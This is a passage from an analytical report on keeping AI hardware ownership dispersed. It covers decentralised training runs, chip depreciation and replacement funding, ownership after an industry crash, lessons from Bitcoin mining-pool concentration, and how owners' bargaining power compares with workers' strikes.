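Pluralis, a company that develops decentralised training, got round this limit by splitting its model into seven consecutive stages. Each machine held one stage, and coordinating programs compressed the intermediate results 100-fold and passed them from stage to stage. Machines holding the same stage averaged 5% of their parameters every 20 training steps. A contributor needed only a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a 200-megabit connection.

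The run got 63% as much training from each unit of computing power as an H100 cluster would. It was also small enough that one town server, running at 40% of its peak speed, could have done the same amount of computation in about 45 days, compared with the 40 days it took Pluralis and its contributors. People were keen to join, however. Applications came from 612 internet addresses, but Pluralis admitted only 208 of them, mostly because it had capped the run at about 60 outside machines at a time.

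Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, go further and train the parts of a model separately. Normally, the early layers of a model can't learn until an error signal has travelled back through all the later ones. BlockTrain instead trains each block of layers on its own to recover the correct text from a version blurred with random noise. Different blocks handle different amounts of noise, and the finished model runs them in order from the most noise to the least. A participant therefore needs only one block and a small shared part of the model.

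So far the evidence comes from very small models. In a test on a single GPU, a model with about 40 million parameters that predicted text one byte at a time reached a perplexity of 3.89, compared with about 3.74 for ordinary training. A shorter run on three machines connected over the internet ended with perplexity still at about 6.1. In simulations, the method worked as well when 86% of updates arrived on time as when all of them did, but quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% did.

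Two of BlockTrain's headline figures could mislead a buyer. Toth and Oprisa report serving a model of 75.8 billion parameters across three machines, but its parameters were random numbers, so the test measured only speed and memory. They also report that a participant's optimiser needs about 500 times less memory than one for the full model, but the model they trained had three equal blocks, so its saving should be closer to threefold.

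### Who governs a joint run

Contributors can own all the machines in a training run and still have no say over the model. The two largest open runs of 2026 divided control differently.

| Decision | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the data | Covenant AI, the company that organised the run | Pluralis |
| Merging updates | Participants, from a list that a validator program selected | Machines belonging to Pluralis |
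| Excluding contributors | The validator, through low scores | Pluralis, by refusing or not renewing a machine's credentials |
| Holding the finished weights | Anyone, under an open licence | Pluralis can assemble them, while each contributor's machine holds one stage |

Neither run was decentralised in the strict sense that Kryś and colleagues use. Avraham and colleagues, who work at Pluralis, acknowledge this about their own run. They also write that no single party ever has the full weights, but Pluralis had machines in all seven stages and saved copies of the stages to cloud storage. Pluralis supplied at least 30% of the computing power, or about 56% if its machines in the middle stages were like those at the two ends.

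Someone needs the power to exclude contributors, because a saboteur could send updates that damage the model. Covenant's validator tested updates on small samples of text to see whether they improved the model, and marked down participants who seemed to be copying others. Whoever writes such a test decides what counts as an improvement. If the organisers wanted the model to avoid criticising a government, for example, the test could reject updates from contributors who trained on newspapers that criticise it.

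Control over payment can matter as much as control over the software. Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards participants with its own tokens. Covenant AI left the network in April 2026. Its founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves had suspended the token rewards for Covenant's projects and effectively controlled the three-person group that approves network upgrades, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Steeves responded but did not address those claims. If Dare is right, one person could cut off the project's funding without interfering with the contributors' hardware.

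A group of regions could write stricter rules before starting a training run. Members could vote on the data and publish the list. Two members could merge the updates separately and compare the results, so that neither could quietly alter the model. Contributors could appeal to an elected board if the group excluded them.

The most useful protection may be the right to leave with a copy of the model. DiLoCo makes this easy because every site already has one. A region that lost a vote could continue training from the latest version, alone or with others. Splitting a model into stages removes this option, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) deliberately goes further, with members training and running a model together without anyone ever assembling the full weights. That stops one member from taking a model that everyone paid for, but it also means a town can't use the model if the other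 members refuse to run their parts.

A training run can continue after contributors leave. A large group left the Pluralis run at once, about two-thirds of the way through, and the model recovered within a few thousand steps. Google's version of DiLoCo continues without sites that don't respond, as long as a minimum number do. These methods have to tolerate missing machines to work, so an owner who withholds hardware will have little leverage unless many others do the same.

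## Paying to replace hardware as it ages

An owner's hardware can become less useful as a check on power because chips break, because they become too expensive to run compared with newer ones, or because the world's total stock of chips grows while the owner's holding stays the same. As in the earlier example of a supply cut-off, growth in the total reduces leverage the most, but breakdowns are a bigger threat to a town that only wants to keep its offices working.

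### Failures and old chips

There are few good public figures on how many AI chips fail permanently. In Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, problems with the chips or their memory caused a little under 60% of the unexpected interruptions. If each of those problems had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 10% of its chips a year, but a restart fixes many faults. If 5% of chips failed each year, 77% of a fleet would still work after five years, compared with 59% if 10% failed each year.

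A working chip is worth running as long as its output is worth more than the electricity, space and staff it needs. Including its share of the server and cooling, an H100 uses about 20 cents of electricity an hour at the price the town pays. It rented for $3.28 an hour in September 2026, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). But a site that can't get more power has another reason to replace old chips (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Nvidia's GB300 does about 1.6 times as much computing per watt as the H100, so the site could do more computing with the power it has.

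Companies disagree about how long chips stay useful. Amazon cut the accounting life of some servers from six years to five in 2025 because technology was moving faster, while CoreWeave kept six years for its GPUs. The companies make these estimates themselves, and a longer life makes reported profits look better. In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Kshirsagar puts the useful life at one to three years.

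Resale prices used to support the pessimists. *How GPUs Became the Newest Financial Asset* (Friedman) puts a new H100 at $25,000 to $40,000 and one more than two years old at $7,000 to $12,000, a loss of about 70% at the midpoints. H100 rents were falling too, from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, according to an index cited in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025).

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers renewed contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, and a few renewed until 2028, six years after the H100 came out. AI agents and open-weight models had increased demand, while expensive memory delayed new servers. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* also argues that open-weight models keep older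 chips useful, though Ornn sells data on chip prices and has an interest in the market.

A three-year life now looks too short, but it's less clear that six years is a safe assumption. The investor Tunguz notes that the B200 cost only $0.28 an hour more to rent than the older H200 in November 2025, and that the gap later widened to $1.80. An old chip can therefore earn more than it did last year even as the gap between its rent and a new chip's grows. A shortage also pushed up these rents, and they could fall quickly when it ends.

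High rents are a problem for a scheme meant to keep owners in control of their machines, because a town short of money would be tempted to rent its server out. At the September 2026 price of $6.75 an hour for a B200, the town could have rented out its eight-chip server for about $39,000 a month if it found a tenant for every hour.

### How fast a share shrinks

If the world's AI compute kept tripling every year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, an owner with 1% who bought nothing would have 0.33% after one year, 0.11% after two and 0.04% after three, even if no chips failed. In general:

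Share after t years = starting share × ((1 − f + b) / g)^t

Here f is the fraction of the owner's chips that fail each year, b is the computing power it buys each year as a fraction of what it already has, and g is the factor by which the world's computing power grows each year. The owner's share of the world's computing power stays constant only if b = g − 1 + f. If the world's computing power triples each year and 5% of the owner's chips fail, the owner has to buy 2.05 times its existing holding every year to keep its share.

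This table leaves out failures:

| World growth per year | 1% share after one year | After two years | After three years | Purchases needed to keep 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.33% | 0.11% | 0.04% | 200% of holding a year |
| 2 times | 0.50% | 0.25% | 0.13% | 100% |
| 1.3 times | 0.77% | 0.59% | 0.46% | 30% |

### The annual bill

Epoch AI expects world spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. An owner paying average prices would have to spend about $10 billion a year to hold 1% of the world's AI compute, which is more than the annual budget of the US National Science Foundation. Chips get about 30% more cost-effective each year, but this doesn't reduce the bill, because everyone else's money buys more too. If world spending grew 70% a year, as the hyperscalers' spending has recently, the bill would reach $49 billion a year in three years.

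By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, the equipment in a one-gigawatt campus costs about $28 billion. Replacing it every five years would average $5.6 billion a year, and replacing it every three years would average $9.3 billion. The buildings and power infrastructure, which cost another $13 billion, last much longer.

But an owner who replaces every chip on time can still lose nearly all its leverage. After five years, the same $28 billion would buy 3.7 times as much computing power. If the world's total had tripled every year, it would be 243 times larger, and the site's share would be about 1.5% of what it was originally.

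Towns that only want an outside option don't need to keep up. A thousand of them could replace their servers every four years for a total of $75 million a year.

### Ways to pay for renewal

A government can pay for new hardware from its budget, owners can charge users, or a fund can pay from its investment returns. A government could also require companies to hand over part of the hardware in every new data centre, or to reserve some of the data centre's capacity for public use.

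| Source | Does it keep up with world growth? | What could a hostile legislature do? |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriations | Only if the legislature keeps raising them | Stop them in the next budget, or sooner |
| User fees | Only if fee income grows as fast as world spending | Divert a public body's fees, or tax a cooperative |
| Endowment | Almost certainly not | Take a public fund, or tax a private one |
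| Levy in capacity | Yes | Repeal it and end access at once |
| Levy in chips | Yes | Repeal it, but leave owners with the chips they have |

Appropriations are the easiest funding to cut. The US Congress used to fund the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years in advance to protect it from political pressure. In July 2025, Congress took back $1.1 billion that it had already approved, and the corporation shut down.

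User fees give owners some independence from the legislature, but not if they have to hand the money to the government first. Congress diverted hundreds of millions of dollars in patent fees from the US Patent and Trademark Office in the 1990s and 2000s. A cooperative that collects its own fees is safer, as long as its members don't leave for a cheaper commercial service. It should set aside part of the replacement cost every year, because a fee that covers only electricity and staff will leave it with old machines and no money to replace them.

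An endowment could protect a town against both problems. If a fund can safely spend 4% of its value each year, it needs about $1.9 million to keep replacing one town's server indefinitely, or $1.9 billion for a thousand towns. Renewing the equipment at a one-gigawatt site would take an endowment of $140 billion, more than twice the size of Harvard's. Holding 1% of world compute would take a $250 billion endowment at current spending, and that endowment would have to grow as fast as world spending.

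An endowment held by a private charitable trust could have legal protection against a state takeover that a state agency's fund would lack. In 1819 the US Supreme Court stopped New Hampshire from rewriting the charter of Dartmouth College, a private institution, to take control of it. Legislatures can still tax a trust, though. In 2025 Congress raised the tax on investment income at the richest private universities to as much as 8%.

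A levy in chips deals with dilution much better. Suppose public owners start with nothing and receive 1% of all new compute worldwide. If the total tripled every year, they would hold 0.67% of the world's compute after one year, 0.89% after two and 0.96% after three. If only the United States imposed the levy, and it kept acquiring 78% of new compute, their share would level off at about 0.78%. Some companies would probably respond by building elsewhere.

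Governments have collected payments in kind before. The US government took some of its oil royalties as oil and used some of that oil to fill the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. It announced the end of the programme in 2009 after a scandal over officials accepting gifts from oil companies. A levy paid in chips would need independent auditors because officials might accept similar gifts and companies would be tempted to hand over their worst machines.

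A cooperative with its own fees and a private endowment would best protect a town's services if the legislature turned hostile. I don't see a similarly safe way to pay for leverage. If the legislature repealed the levy, owners could keep the chips they had already received, but with the total tripling in a year, their share would fall by two-thirds. Putting the levy in a constitution would make repeal harder. Since 1976 Alaska's constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the Permanent Fund, and it bars legislators from spending the principal.

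### Who would own the hardware after a crash

A crash in the AI industry could undo years of dispersing hardware ownership. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that unless regulators act first, dominant companies could absorb their rivals, as happened in the railway busts. Blakeley (2026), in *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Big Tech Will Be Scarier Than Ever*, also expects a bust to concentrate power.

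Debt could force small owners to give up their hardware. Suppose a cooperative borrows 80% of the $3 million it needs for ten servers and repays the loan evenly over four years. After one year it owes $1.8 million. If a glut has reduced the servers' value to $1 million, the cooperative can't clear the debt by selling them. If members have also left for cheap commercial services, it may miss a payment and lose the servers to its lender. A company with plenty of cash could then buy the hardware.

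Lenders can weaken a cooperative's control even without a crash. Wing VC's *How the GPU Became Collateral* finds that lenders base interest rates much more on the tenant's credit and contract length than on the chips' resale value. One borrower paid rates 3.25 percentage points apart on loans for the same type of chip. A cooperative could therefore borrow more cheaply by leasing its machines to a hyperscaler for years, but it would give up the control it wanted from ownership.

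History supports Wheeler's concern. Kshirsagar writes that railways consolidated after the Panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American track. After the dot-com crash, a few large carriers bought much of the bankrupt telecom companies' fibre. Farmers and internet companies still benefited because tracks and fibre lasted for decades and regulation limited what the owners could charge. Kshirsagar doubts that AI chips will bring such lasting benefits, and predicts that two-year-old H100s would be nearly worthless in a 2027 bust.

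The H100's rental price in 2026 makes that prediction look too strong, although a bust would probably end the shortage that kept the price up. Kshirsagar is mainly concerned with whether new companies could use old chips to compete with the hyperscalers, which is much harder than what a town would need to do. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s. At Friedman's prices for older chips, those would cost $224,000 to $384,000, not counting the servers that hold them, and a crash could lower that further. Two new eight-chip servers that can run the same model cost about $600,000.

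Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, proposes that governments buy data centres while prices are low. If smaller cloud companies and the separate entities that own many data centres go bankrupt, Congress could authorise national laboratories and state computing projects to buy their sites for a public cloud. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds could also buy assets cheaply, which would spread ownership without giving the public any control.

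The hyperscalers might also have less money for acquisitions than Wheeler's warning implies. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the five largest will spend more than $800 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. They would still find it easier to borrow than a cooperative would, though.

The sell-off in autumn 2026 has not yet clearly made hardware cheaper. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly half from their October high, but H100 rents rose by almost 60% over the year, according to the newspaper 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026). It adds that tighter credit may explain part of the rise, perhaps because companies that couldn't borrow to buy chips had to rent them. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that consumer graphics cards had become 35% more expensive in three months, and James (2026),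 in *Whether it's Black Friday or a CEO scandal*, reported in mid-November that falling share prices had not made them cheaper.

There are some signs of a glut, however. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) found that in the last week of November rents rose for the H100, H200 and B200 but fell for the B300. So far, small buyers seem to have faced tighter credit while hardware has remained expensive.

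A longer slump would help owners who had no debt, because their share would shrink more slowly. If world compute grew by 30% a year instead of tripling, an owner who started with 1% and bought nothing more would still have 0.46% after three years.

Public buyers would need to set money aside before a crash, since tax revenue usually falls in a recession and most American states have to balance their budgets. Having that money could also help regulators block takeovers. US merger law sometimes allows a harmful takeover if the target company is failing and can't find a less harmful buyer. If a public fund had made a reasonable offer for a bankrupt company's data centres, a hyperscaler would struggle to argue that nobody else would buy them.

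## Keeping control from gathering in a few operators: the record of Bitcoin mining

Owners who can afford to keep replacing their chips may still lose control of them if they all hire the same few operators. Bitcoin mining has the longest record of this problem. Anyone can buy a mining machine, and people in dozens of countries own them. But most owners let a service called a mining pool decide what their machines work on, and in recent years about six pool operators have produced more than 95% of Bitcoin's new blocks.

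### Why miners join pools

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no bank or company to record who has paid whom. Its users keep copies of a shared ledger, and about every ten minutes a miner adds a batch of new transactions, called a block. To do this, the miner must guess numbers until one, combined with the block's contents and put through a scrambling formula, gives a result below a set target. Nobody knows a faster method. The software adjusts the target every 2,016 blocks, so blocks keep arriving at about the same rate however many machines are guessing (Albrecher, Fouque and Goffard, 2025, *Hashpower allocation in Pay-per-Share blockchain mining pools*). The winner gets 3.125 new bitcoins plus transaction fees, worth about $270,000 at early October 2026 prices.

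Suppose a miner has one hundred-thousandth of the network's computing power, or about 50 modern machines. The network produces about 52,560 blocks a year, so the miner wins an average of 0.53 a year, worth about $142,000. But the number of wins follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of winning nothing in a year is e^(−0.53), or 59%. The chance of winning nothing for two years is 35%, and the miner has to pay for electricity all that time.

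A pool combines many miners' machines and shares out the rewards. Members show how much work they have done by sending the pool near-misses, which are guesses that meet an easier target. A pool with 20% of the network finds about 10,500 blocks a year, and luck typically changes that total by only 1%. As a member, the small miner would therefore get close to $142,000 every year, minus a fee. Compass Mining (2026), which negotiated a discount for its customers at a pool called SpiderPool, lists the pool's standard fee as 4%. That would cost the small miner about $5,700 a year, a small price for removing a 59% chance of earning nothing.

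In return, the pool usually chooses which transactions go into the block. The member's machine receives only the data it needs for guessing, not the full list. A pool can therefore refuse to process someone's payments even though the machines it uses belong to thousands of other people. If it has more than half the network, it can also reject every block that other miners find. Hacking Distributed's *In Ghash Bitcoin Trusts* (2014) explains that such a pool couldn't take people's bitcoins but could make them impossible to spend. A smaller share is also dangerous. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*, by the developer b10c (2025), notes that a pool with 40% has about an even chance of outpacing all the others over six blocks, which would let it rewrite recent transaction history.

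### From GHash.io to late 2026

In June 2014 the pool GHash.io exceeded half of the network's computing power. Mining then became more dispersed, was most decentralised in May 2017, and later concentrated again. The table combines b10c's figures with those in Blockworks' *Everything in Bitcoin is decentralized — except the blocks* for 2014 and Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* for 2026. The last two columns count AntPool together with the smaller pools that seem to follow it.

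| Date | Two largest pools | Six largest pools | Two largest, with AntPool's associates | Six largest, with AntPool's associates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | About 60% | – | – | – |
| May 2017 | Under 30% | Under 65% | – | – |
| 2019–2022 | About 35% | About 75% | – | – |
| December 2023 | Over 55% | 90% | 60–70% | 96–99% |
| April 2025 | About 50% | – | Over 60% | Over 95% |
| Early October 2026 | 48% | 85% | 58% | 95% |

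The October figures cover about a week of blocks, so luck could shift a large pool's share by two or three percentage points. Foundry, an American pool, had 27% that week and AntPool had 21%, compared with 32% and 15% in Hashrate Index's May figures. Bitmain owns AntPool and is also the world's dominant maker of mining machines, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Pools for 2026*. A similar position in AI would be Nvidia also operating one of the largest services that run workloads on other people's chips.

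Standard measures of concentration can miss this. D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization* calculated a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 1,491 in June 2026 and labelled mining "unconcentrated", even though three pools had more than half the network. On the October shares, the index is about 1,620 if every pool is independent. If AntPool's associates count as part of AntPool, it is about 2,150, which is above the US threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market.

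### How b10c linked separate pools to AntPool

The public record of blocks can't reveal these ties, because each associated pool puts its own name on the blocks it finds. *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* (b10c, 2024) instead compared the jobs that pools send to their members' machines. Each job contains about a dozen digital fingerprints of the transactions in the proposed block, and each fingerprint covers about twice as many transactions as the one before. Two pools' fingerprints match only if both pools chose the same transactions in the same order.

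b10c gave more weight to the fingerprints that cover more transactions, so if the first seven of ten match, the score is only 12.5%. The study used 690,000 jobs from 24 pools and pool configurations, collected between June and September 2024. Two pools that probably ran the standard software independently scored 1%. AntPool scored 99% with Poolin, 98% with BTC.com and 32% with Braiins. In August, Binance Pool switched from SpiderPool's list of transactions to AntPool's. An operator can thus pass on the control that its members gave it without any of them changing a setting.

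Other evidence supports this. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2023) found that several pools' rewards were being consolidated with AntPool's. AntPool had mined 26.6% of that December's blocks, and the other pools in the group about 12%. *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks* (b10c, 2025) reported that AntPool and four nominally separate pools sent out jobs with the same fault, which would have produced invalid blocks.

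One possible reason is insurance. Many pools pay members for every near-miss, whether or not the pool finds a block, so the pool bears the risk of bad luck. A pool with 0.4% of the network, as Poolin had in 2024, finds about 18 blocks in an average month. Finding four fewer is common and would cost it over $1 million at the October 2026 price. In posts reproduced in TFTC's *Bitcoin mining pool centralization*, b10c repeated speculation that Bitmain covers such losses if the pool uses Bitmain's choice of transactions. If that is right, small pools gave up control in return for protection against bad luck, as small miners did.

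b10c cautions that nobody has proved that one entity controls the group. In August 2026, when SpiderPool found two competing blocks at the same time, the associated pools did not all build on the same one, as b10c (2026) reported in *SpiderPool mines two blocks at same height 963853*. b10c suspects that some of them get their jobs from different but connected computers. The pools are probably closer to franchises than to branches of one company, but their members still have fewer independent choices than the names suggest.

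Owners are also more widely spread across countries than the pools that direct their machines. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* places about 48% of mining power outside the United States and China at the end of 2025. But Alejandro de la Torre, who runs a small pool called DMND, told Blockworks that the five largest pools were split between those two countries. He worries that governments could control most blocks by approaching a few operators.

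### Does pooling have to end in concentration?

The economists Lin William Cong, Zhiguo He and Jiasun Li argued in *Decentralized Mining in Centralized Pools* (2021) that one pool need not dominate. A miner can divide its machines among several pools to smooth its income, so it gains little from a pool being larger. In their model, large pools also charge higher fees and therefore attract proportionally fewer new machines. Foundry's share reached 30% in January 2023 and has stayed near that level, which fits their argument fairly well. The argument is less reassuring about the risk that a few pools dominate together or have hidden ties to one another.

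Whether mining centralises also depends on how easily miners can switch pools. In the model in *Decent-BRM* (Srivastava and Gujar, 2024), a new miner spreads its machines across pools if switching is free, but mining becomes centralised above a certain switching cost.

Ownership of the machines may become concentrated for a different reason. Arnosti and Weinberg (2018), in *Bitcoin*, model miners who compete for a fixed prize and receive shares of it in proportion to their computing power. Each miner keeps buying machines until the extra reward no longer covers the cost. A miner whose cost per unit of computing power is c ends up with this share:

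Share = 1 − c / c*

Here c* is the cost at which mining stops being worthwhile, and it settles at the level where all the shares add up to 100%. Suppose there are eleven miners, and ten have the same costs:

| Cost advantage of the eleventh miner | Its share | Share of each other miner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 9% |
| 20% | 26% | 7% |
| 50% | 52% | 5% |

If a miner's costs are 20% below a competitor's and the competitor stays in the market, the miner ends up with at least 20% of that market. Economies of scale concentrate mining further. If rewards are proportional to investment raised to the power of 1.01, rather than to investment itself, the market has room for at most 101 miners.

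The same formula is a better warning for schemes that expect owners to live off renting out their chips than for towns that run AI for their own offices. Those towns aren't competing for a fixed prize, and demand for AI can grow as more of it becomes available. If they were competing with DeepSeek for a fixed prize, the formula would give DeepSeek at least 55% of the market, because even the ten busy, shared town servers described earlier cost 1.1 cents per request, against DeepSeek's 0.5 cents.

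### When miners left

GHash.io's members showed that owners could restrain an operator by leaving. In January 2014, the pool's share of Bitcoin's mining power fell from over 42% to 38% in a day as miners left, according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Miners Ditch Ghash.io Pool Over Fears of 51% Attack*. The pool promised to restrict new registrations, but its low fees and good service kept attracting miners.

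When the mining pool GHash.io passed half of the Bitcoin network's computing power in June 2014, Bitcoin's price fell by as much as 11% in 12 hours. CoinDesk's *BitFury Pulls 1PH/s of Mining Power from Ghash.io Amid Community Uproar* (2014) reported that BitFury, a company that ran large mining sites, withdrew 1.5 petahashes per second from the pool, roughly 1.5% of the network's computing power, and said it would withdraw more. In July the pool agreed to stay below 40%, according to *GHash commits to 39.99% hashrate cap at mining summit* (Pick, 2014). Pick adds that nobody had seen suspicious activity, so miners left because of what the pool might do. The pool's influence faded over the following months.

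Leaving was effective in 2014 because everyone could see GHash.io's share and miners had a financial reason to act, since their coins and machines would lose value if confidence in Bitcoin fell. It also helped that one large owner was willing to move first. Hidden ties between pools weaken this check. A miner who left AntPool for Poolin in the summer of 2024 would have kept working on almost exactly the same blocks.

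An owner can still switch pools easily by changing the pool's address in the machine's settings, although ViaBTC's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Switch Checklist After the SBI Crypto Closure* advises miners to save their records and confirm that payments arrive. The ease of redirecting machines can also help criminals. Braiins' *SECURITY ALERT* describes an attacker who rerouted internet traffic to send miners with unencrypted connections to an imposter pool, without breaking into the miners' systems or the real pool.

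If one pool refuses a customer's transaction, the customer can also wait for another pool to include it. In January 2025 b10c concluded that F2Pool, another large pool, might be leaving out transactions from addresses under US sanctions, but other pools included them in later blocks. Even if pools with 97% of the network's computing power refused a transaction, the remaining 3% would include it after about five and a half hours on average. A majority could block it permanently only by also rejecting the other pools' blocks, which everyone would notice.

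### Letting miners build their own blocks

Stratum V2, a newer standard for communication between miners and pools, could let owners choose transactions again without giving up steady income. In its job declaration option, the miner proposes a block, the pool checks it, and the miner's machines then work on it. The mining company GoMining built the first known block this way in June 2026, through the pool DMND, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Mining Pool DMND Mines First Known Stratum V2 Block*. GoMining used the option to include payments from its own product, so commercial interest may drive adoption more than fear of censorship does.

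Stratum V2 is still used very little. Spark's *Bitcoin Hashrate Distribution* reports that seven organisations, with about 75% of the network, joined the standard's working group in May 2026. By the middle of the year, only Braiins and DMND were running it in production. A pool can also use the standard's encrypted connections while still choosing the transactions itself. OCEAN, a pool that lets miners build blocks through a different system, had 2.9% of the network in October, and DMND was too small to appear in Hashrate Index's list. Among pools open to outside miners, miner-built blocks therefore probably account for no more than about 3% of the total.

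crypto.news' *Foundry and AntPool back Stratum V2 protocol* points out that if the protocol were more widely adopted, the same large pools would keep their share of computing power but would no longer decide what goes into blocks. They would still handle payouts. *SV2 Extensions for Payout Verification and Job Size at Scale* (NexusPool by SH, 2026) notes that until a pool finds a block, miners can't check how it will divide the reward, and proposes an extension to fix this.

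### AI networks that pay in tokens

Some AI hardware networks copy Bitcoin by paying people in digital tokens to contribute chips. Liberman and Liberman (2026), in *We watched social media concentrate*, describe Gonka, an inference network they created, as decentralised and governed by its community. They cite Bitcoin as a model, with thousands of independent operators and no central gatekeeper. That fairly describes who owns the mining machines, but not who builds the blocks.

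A prospective member should ask who writes the network's software, who sends work to the machines, and who holds the votes. Akash, a marketplace for computing capacity that opened in 2020, does fairly well on the second question, because providers bid for each job and the customer chooses among them. A popular website that ranked the bids could still steer most customers to a few providers. Overclock Labs, the company that started Akash, has written much of its software, so owners depend on the company to keep updating it or on someone else being able to take over that work.

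Voting power on Akash depends on how many tokens a person has locked up in the network. People usually assign those tokens to a validator, an operator that helps maintain the network's records, and the validator votes on their behalf if they don't vote themselves. Control can therefore gather in a few validators, much as it has in mining pools. Gonka ties votes to the computing power that participants have proved they supply. This prevents someone from buying votes without supplying hardware, but it can favour operators over owners. If a thousand towns each supplied the same computing power and 600 of them let one company join the network on their behalf, that company could cast 60% of the votes.

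The software also determines what work the network rewards. Uko (2026), in *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts*, describes Pearl, a network that doesn't check whether its participants' calculations come from real AI work. According to the study Uko reports, participants were mostly multiplying random numbers. The alleged 320,000 GPUs would match roughly 45,000 H100s at peak speed, over a hundred times the minimum hardware used for Covenant-72B at any one time. Tokens can attract a lot of hardware, but its owners will do whatever work the software pays for.

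### Where the comparison with Bitcoin fails

An owner of AI hardware would usually find it harder to change operators than a miner does. Any pool can use any mining machine, but an AI service needs particular models, enough memory and customers who will follow it to a new operator. Contracts can also slow the move, as the notice period in the Colossus 1 lease shows. But AI chips have many uses, while a Bitcoin mining machine is nearly worthless for anything but mining. An owner of AI chips therefore has better alternatives outside a network, but also less reason to stay and fight over how it is run.

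AI work is also harder to check than mining, because verifying a model's answer may mean running the model again, while anyone can verify a miner's answer almost instantly. AI networks therefore need auditors or scoring programs, and whoever controls these gains power over the other participants, as in the joint training runs described earlier. AI work also has no public record from which outsiders could calculate each operator's share.

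A small group of dissenters can protect people better in Bitcoin than in AI. One honest pool can eventually process almost anyone's payment, because each payment takes up very little of a block. Operators with 3% of AI capacity could probably serve a newspaper that the others had cut off, but they couldn't serve a whole country.

### Rules for a network of owners

The record of Bitcoin mining suggests the following rules for owners who share operators. The 20% limit is a judgement call, since AI has no exact equivalent of Bitcoin's 50% threshold.

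| Rule | Sign that someone is breaking it |
|---|---|
| Owners can change operators within a day at little cost | Notice periods get longer, or a practice switch fails |
| No operator runs more than 20% of the hardware, including through associates | Supposedly separate operators have the same faults or pay into the same accounts |
| Anyone who insures an operator's income has no say over what runs | An insurer requires the operator to use its software |
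| Owners choose which models and customers their machines serve | Nearly all owners leave the operator's default settings unchanged |
| At least two independent teams maintain compatible software | Only one team's version works with the network |
| Each owner has one vote, however many chips or tokens it holds | A few delegates cast most of the votes |
| Operators publish what they run and for whom | Reports arrive late or leave out large customers |

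Monitors could adapt b10c's method to look for hidden ties between operators that claim to be independent. They could send each operator the same questions and compare the answers, errors and outage times. Matching answers alone wouldn't prove much, because two operators may have chosen the same open-weight model. If both also changed versions or failed at the same time, the owners would have good reason to ask who really ran the machines.

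Limits on operators' size need not cost much. In a network of a thousand towns with one server each, a 20% limit would let an operator run 200 servers, twenty times the number needed for a reasonably efficient inference site. Even a 5% limit would allow 50 servers each, so the towns could support twenty operators. The towns would have to turn down volume discounts that encourage them to choose the same operator, like the one that cut SpiderPool's fee from 4% to 1% for Compass Mining's customers.

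## Comparing the bargaining power of hardware owners with that of workers

Owners who keep control of their machines still need a way to make a government or a large company change its policy. Workers have done this by striking, and the case for distributing ownership depends on hardware owners being able to do something similar once AI does most of the work. But chips are easier to replace than workers and can run for anyone who holds them, so owners would need stronger organisation than most unions have.

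### Why strikes work

In March 1920, rebel soldiers occupied Berlin and declared a new German government. The trade unions called a general strike, which stopped trains, power and newspapers, and many civil servants refused to carry out orders. The rebels had weapons but couldn't run the country by themselves, and the coup collapsed within five days.

Wright (2000), in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, distinguishes structural power, which workers have because of their place in the economy, from associational power, which comes from organisations such as unions and political parties. Silver (2003), in *Forces of Labor*, divides structural power into two kinds. Workers have marketplace bargaining power when their skills are scarce, unemployment is low, or they can live on other income. They have workplace bargaining power when stopping one part of a tightly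 linked process stops the rest.

In December 1936, car workers in Flint, Michigan, used workplace bargaining power by occupying several General Motors plants, including one that held dies the company needed to stamp many of its car bodies. A few thousand strikers halted most of GM's production, and after 44 days the company recognised their union. The occupation also kept replacement workers out, and Michigan's governor declined to have troops evict the strikers.

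Workers have had this kind of power over governments too. Silver finds that it grew in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, as states came to depend on workers to fight wars and make weapons. Governments expanded workers' rights to keep them loyal.

Schmalz, Ludwig and Webster (2018) point out in *The Power Resources Approach* that employers can weaken workers by moving, reorganising or automating production. Between 1980 and 2000, the share of American workers in unions fell from 20.9% to 11.9%. A government can also replace strikers. In 1981, President Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, while supervisors, military controllers and non-striking controllers kept much of the traffic moving.

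### Six differences between labour and hardware

| Question | Labour | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone seize it? | A state can force people to work, but skilled effort is hard to compel | A chip works just as well for whoever takes it |
| Can its owner sell it for good? | No, people can only hire out their labour | Yes, unless the law forbids it |
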